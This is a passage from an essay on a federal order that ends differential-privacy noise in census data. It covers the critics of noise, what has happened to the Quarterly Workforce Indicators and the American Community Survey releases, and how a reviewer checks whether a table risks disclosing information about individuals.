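The last two totals both include the North Bend brewery. Adding them and subtracting South Bend's 28 leaves twice that brewery's number of employees, so it has (20 + 32 − 28) ÷ 2 = 12. Subtraction then gives 5 employees at the North Bend bottler, 8 at the South Bend brewery and 20 at the South Bend bottler.

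Dwork and colleagues go too far in saying that this can't be fixed without noise. The order counts rounding as coarsening, and if the agency rounded the four totals to the nearest 5, readers could infer only that the North Bend brewery has between 7 and 13 employees. The agency could also drop the total for publicly owned companies. The example does show that an agency that doesn't add noise must check every table against every other and give up detail whenever a combination reveals too much. That is a far bigger job with billions of census statistics than with four totals.

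They also consider the order political. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. The order itself does not mention citizenship. If its purpose is to make individuals' status identifiable, it conflicts with a federal law it leaves in place, which forbids publishing anything that identifies a person's answers. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for the 2030 census use the order as a reason to stop asking about race and ethnicity.

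### Researchers who object to the noise

Opposition to noise predates this administration. Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery (2020), in *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities in the United States*, tested an early version of the 2020 census system on death rates. A death rate divides deaths by population, so an error in a small population count can change it a lot. They found larger distortions for Black and Hispanic people than for White people, and in rural areas. Studies of health disparities often focus on these groups. Alabama sued the Bureau over the noise before the 2020 redistricting data came out, but the case ended without a ruling against the Bureau, and states drew their maps with the noisy data.

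Noise can also make figures hard to interpret. Simon Kissane, a commenter on Dwork and colleagues' post, points out that the 2020 census lists 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a New York village of Hasidic Jews. That count may be correct, or it may come from a wrongly completed form or from the added noise. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who hosted the post, concedes that differential privacy can give absurd-sounding results such as negative populations.

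Despite that error, the formal guarantee in 2020 was weak. The Bureau used an ε of about 17 for the redistricting data on people, which lets an attacker's odds grow by a factor of tens of millions. Desfontaines explains that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it preserved the most useful detail of the options that stopped the reconstruction attack. By that account, the protection depends more on tests against known attacks than on the formal guarantee.

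The critics' evidence is a good reason to use less noise or publish better guidance on its size, but it only weakly supports this order, because the alternatives harm the same small groups most. A researcher can allow for noise of known size when estimating a rural county's death rate, but can't estimate that rate at all if the county is merged into a larger region.

### What has happened to the data

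The starkest estimate concerns the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which break down hiring and pay by county, industry, age and sex. The Census Bureau protects them by multiplying each employer's figures by a secret factor that stays the same from quarter to quarter, so averaging across quarters doesn't remove it. *Dynamically Consistent Noise Infusion and Partially Synthetic Data as Confidentiality Protection Measures* calls this permanent multiplicative noise. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) says that only 10 percent of the published data could still be released under other methods. It attributes this figure to a simulation by the Bureau but doesn't describe the simulation. The other 90 percent could consist mostly of very small cells, in which case national and state figures would still be published.

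That loss hasn't happened yet. The Bureau issued the indicators as usual in September, according to *Census Bureau Releases 2026 Q3 Quarterly Workforce Indicators Data* (2026). The indicators rely on state records, and agreements with 12 states require noise. The Bureau is honouring those agreements until it can renegotiate them.

The American Community Survey, the main source of local figures on income, housing and education, came out about seven weeks late, on October 29. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the survey's more detailed tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that any data had gone missing. This is mildly reassuring, but the release covers mainly places with at least 65,000 residents, where the risk of exposing someone is lowest. The five-year estimates will be a harder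 test because they cover much smaller places. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release them in January 2027. Four of their five years of data will still have the old protections, and the first five-year estimates entirely without noise will be those for 2029.

Reports conflict on what the Bureau expects to lose. After the August conference, Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported, from attendees' notes, that officials had confirmed whole datasets would disappear. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) said of the same session that the Bureau was not discontinuing any products. Both could be nearly right if a product survives with far fewer tables. Most economic indicators already rely on suppression and will barely change. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans a demonstration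 dataset in mid-2027. Officials warned that the last redistricting file without noise, from 1980, had no voting-age population and gave block-level figures only in some areas. A new president could revoke the order before 2030, but much of the preparation will be over by then.

### Reviewing a release before it goes out

Whatever methods are allowed, somebody has to decide whether a particular table, model or report is safe enough. The diabetes counts show what to look for. Suppose the agency has merged Brook and Corley and plans to publish counts of 41 and 30.

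The reviewer starts with what is already public, including other publishers' figures. If Brook's only clinic reported 27 diabetes patients in its annual report, subtraction gives Corley's 3. The reviewer also checks last year's tables, because if a town's count rose by one after a single family moved in, the change reveals something about that family. For a trained model, the equivalent of last year's tables is an earlier version that outsiders can still use. Software can do much of this checking. For each number the agency wants to hide, a linear program finds the smallest and largest values that fit everything published so far. A narrow range means outsiders can estimate the number closely. If the agency uses noise, the reviewer also checks how much of the privacy budget earlier releases have used.

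The reviewer next has to consider side information, meaning what outsiders already know, which no program can list. In a town of 200 people, two of Corley's three patients may know about each other, and they can infer from a count of 3 that there is exactly one more. The reviewer has to decide which outsiders might plausibly try to learn something from the release, such as a stranger with a search engine, a colleague, an insurer or an ex-husband. Trying the attack with what each of them would know is better than imagining it.

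The same review should weigh the value of publishing, because withholding a figure also does harm. Dwork and colleagues borrow an example from Nathan Goldschlag, in which someone who wants to open a brewery gives up because the county's employment figures are missing. A health planner deciding whether Corley needs a weekly diabetes clinic may only need to know that the town has fewer than ten patients, and the agency can say so without giving the number. A researcher studying rural diabetes needs the exact records, and could use them in a secure data centre whose staff check results before releasing them. If neither approach meets a real need, the agency has to accept some risk or some error. It can make that choice sensibly only for one release at a time, considering the particular readers and attackers. The Commerce order removes one of the options before the review starts.
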